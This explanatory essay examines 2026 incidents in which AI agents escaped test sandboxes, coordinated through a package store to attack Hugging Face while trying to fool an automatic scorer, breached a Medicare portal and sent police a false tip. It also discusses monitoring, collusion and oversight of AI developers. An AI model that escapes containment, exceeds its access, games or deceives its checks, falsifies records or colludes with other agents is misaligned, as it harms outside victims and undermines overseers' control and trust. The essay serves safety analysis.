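In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through a particular flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

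Two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to investigate what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had found the answer in the intended way.

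About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They gained access to dozens of servers and obtained some private data. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents brought down the package store. The security team blocked a known flaw and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, but the people in charge did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. On 11 July they were running commands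 on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

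The company called the incident a "warning shot", and it fits the definition above. The harm was visible and limited, and the incident showed that agents could escape their restrictions and organise a large attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI paused some of its training on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

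### Medicare and the false police tip

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

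Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it when it searched the records of billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent the news.

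Australia responded quickly once ministers knew of the OpenAI breach. By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says one recommendation was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour within a set time. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator.

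Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes incidents in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September.

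In one of these cases, Claude sent a police department a false tip about a murder. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I may have information regarding this case." *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the tip went to the Philadelphia police in July, that it was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic restricted its models' internet access during testing.

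| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the developer noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | 8 days | 10 days (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, searching old records | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic | Up to about two months | 10 to 14 weeks |

These delays are very short compared with the decades-long delays for lead and cigarettes. The harm was also easy to trace. Investigators could follow an attack back to particular agents and read what those agents had written while carrying it out, whereas nobody could trace one child's poor test score to exhaust fumes. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the idea that harm from misaligned AI is simply latent.

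But even a sudden break-in did not always attract attention by itself. The agency that runs Medicare's portal did not notice the intrusion, and Philadelphia's police had no reason to think an AI had written the tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search behind Anthropic's first disclosures found four cases. If those were the only ones, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

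### How the predictions have done

The Hugging Face agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and they left a long written record. This contradicts the strongest form of Bostrom's prediction, in which misaligned systems stay quiet until they are strong enough to win.

The investigation provides less evidence about systems that set out to deceive people. Greenblatt (2026), summarising it, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put a great deal of work into falsifying their own records, but they did so to deceive the automatic scorer. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found small, obvious tests of this kind and could not rule out better-hidden examples. Agents that used the same techniques against human investigators would leave a much less reliable record.

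Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot that may also be the last clear one, because later agents could cover their tracks and companies could play down what they find (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, but Cotra had studied the transcripts.

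The incident also bears on Boaz Barak's argument that today's misalignment is bounded. As Barak would expect, the agents had the narrow aim of passing a test. Barak also thinks that one model can monitor another with little risk of collusion. But at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents with separate tasks helped one another, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A model assigned to monitor others might behave differently, but developers now have more reason to check.

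Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fits the period after 21 July well, but not the eight weeks before. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May. After the outage in July, the company opened a security incident and fixed particular flaws, but it did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for its ability to contain them. This is close to what we would expect from Tkeshelashvili's account. OpenAI changed its behaviour in response to an event with an outside victim that had already gone public, much as deaths near New York had halted sales of leaded gasoline in 1925.

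Without such a victim, a developer can keep an incident quiet for longer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

People disagreed about what even an obvious warning meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic" and fixable with better security and training. OpenAI has some evidence for this approach. When it gave models the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in if they had been running on those tests. That estimate may be too favourable,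 because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

The wider consequences are harder to attribute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Reuters reported in December that six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but said that no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

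### What the repairs can show

Most of the repairs deal with sudden failures. OpenAI is isolating its test computers more strictly and training its models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test before they take effect. If these measures work, a year without another break-in will be good evidence that break-ins have become rare.

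A company could truthfully report that serious incidents had fallen by 90 percent, but this would be almost no evidence about whether chatbots are making people's beliefs less accurate or their judgment less independent. The repairs raise the chance of detecting an escape but don't change the chance of detecting a slow harm. Many people would still conclude that AI had become safe. People could have made the same mistake about the 1926 regulations on mixing leaded gasoline.

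A reasonable objection to separating fast and slow harms so sharply is that they may have a common cause. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earns good ratings has also learned to earn a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted. If the two kinds of failure do share this cause, training models not to chase scores might reduce both.

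But the break-in was also evidence that the slower problem exists. A model could learn to stop attacking servers and still flatter its users, so a developer would still have to measure the slower problem to know whether the training had fixed it.

### Whether there is a reassuring consensus

There is no consensus about the most extreme risks of AI like the earlier one about lead. *Forbes Australia* reported that Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to a September newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

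Experts who agree on the facts of the July attack still draw different lessons from it. One expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said the real concern was weak safeguards around a very capable system, not that the AI had become malicious. Cotra thinks the agents' motives were among the most worrying parts of the incident.

There is more agreement that the products now on sale are fairly safe in ordinary use. Hubinger judges current models to be low-risk. Anthropic concluded in September that the misaligned behaviour in its earlier incidents was unlikely to arise unless someone had instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. These statements are mostly about break-ins, and may well be correct about them. They could become a reassuring consensus if people applied them to unstudied harms, as happened with the cautious report on leaded gasoline.

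A slow harm can continue even when experts disagree openly. The tobacco companies needed only a widespread belief that the link between smoking and disease was unsettled. Most of the public argument about AI concerns a sudden catastrophe, so experts could keep arguing about takeover while hardly anyone checked for a small yearly loss of skill or judgment.

### Who pays for the evidence and who controls it

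The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more open than most lead research in Robert Kehoe's time, but OpenAI still had much control over it. The company set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, METR and Redwood. It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of model access for the analysis.

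The agreed questions left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would show how large a danger the incident revealed. The investigators also could not run the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They published the limits of their work and stated that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. General Motors had offered nothing comparable in its contract with the Bureau of Mines. Readers who commented on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, were still dissatisfied. One pointed out that the investigators' access to future incidents depended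 on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted them to have the kind of independence that air-crash investigators have.

The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI to analyse it. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. *How good are slop-vestigators* tests how well AI models investigate such incidents, and reports that none recovered more than 51 percent of the findings in its marking scheme. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that a swarm of agents had come from inside an AI company. This held even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so a bias towards their own developer cannot fully explain it.

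Employees are another source of evidence. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he did it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

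It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right, but the dismissals could reduce the flow of evidence even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. A colleague who was unsure of the rules might also decide to tell an outside evaluator less.

The comparison with tobacco is weakened by the fact that cigarette companies never announced that their product might kill everyone. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies protect themselves in a new way, by talking about extreme future dangers, which draws attention away from present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. It notes that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in 2023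 did not observe it themselves. It also says that European politicians adopted the language of extinction during negotiations over the EU's AI Act and later weakened the law.

This would be a version of the "industrial distraction" that tobacco companies practised when they paid for research on other causes of cancer. But the timing does not show that the warnings caused the EU to weaken its law, and Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement between the companies is unlikely. Many people who warn about extreme risks have no AI product to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on present harms to users, which they would probably have withheld if they were trying to distract people from those harms.

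AI companies' warnings about catastrophe make it harder to accuse the companies of denying danger, and they give regulators a reason to act. The warnings are less useful for finding slow harm, because a company can be sincere about the risk of catastrophe and still have a financial reason not to find out whether its most popular chatbot harms people.

### What would settle the question

The three predictions about warnings would be easier to judge if companies recorded small failures as well as large ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Investigators could then check whether each serious incident had earlier signs and what staff did about them. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if staff usually saw the signs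 and stopped the activity, and Tkeshelashvili would be right if staff usually filed them as technical faults. Serious incidents with no earlier signs, in closely watched systems, would support Bostrom.

Tests for misbehaviour would be more useful if developers stated how much the tests were likely to miss. If a developer's monitors caught all of 30 faults that an outside group had deliberately hidden, they would probably miss fewer than 10 percent of faults of that kind. The people who built the monitors should not know the faults in advance, because monitors that catch familiar faults may miss new ones.

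Detecting slow harm requires comparing people who use AI a great deal with people who use it little. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, so the best method would be random assignment, for example by randomly choosing which schools or offices get an AI system first. Researchers could then test how well people reason without help, how accurate their beliefs are, and how often they make decisions they later regret.

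Such a study need not be enormous. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for lead. If a quarter of each group ended up behaving like the other, because people found AI elsewhere or ignored the AI they had, it would take about 6,270 in each group. Assigning whole schools or offices instead of individuals would raise the number further.

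Outside researchers would also need to see how people use these systems. Companies could give them protected access to conversations, or governments could require it, as the FDA required opioid makers to study addiction. Reporting rules designed for break-ins, like those Australia is considering, would not be enough unless they also covered harm that builds up across ordinary conversations.

Finally, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, recording how much AI they used even as one model replaced another. A one-year trial could find no difference between the groups even if a loss of skill appeared in the fourth year.
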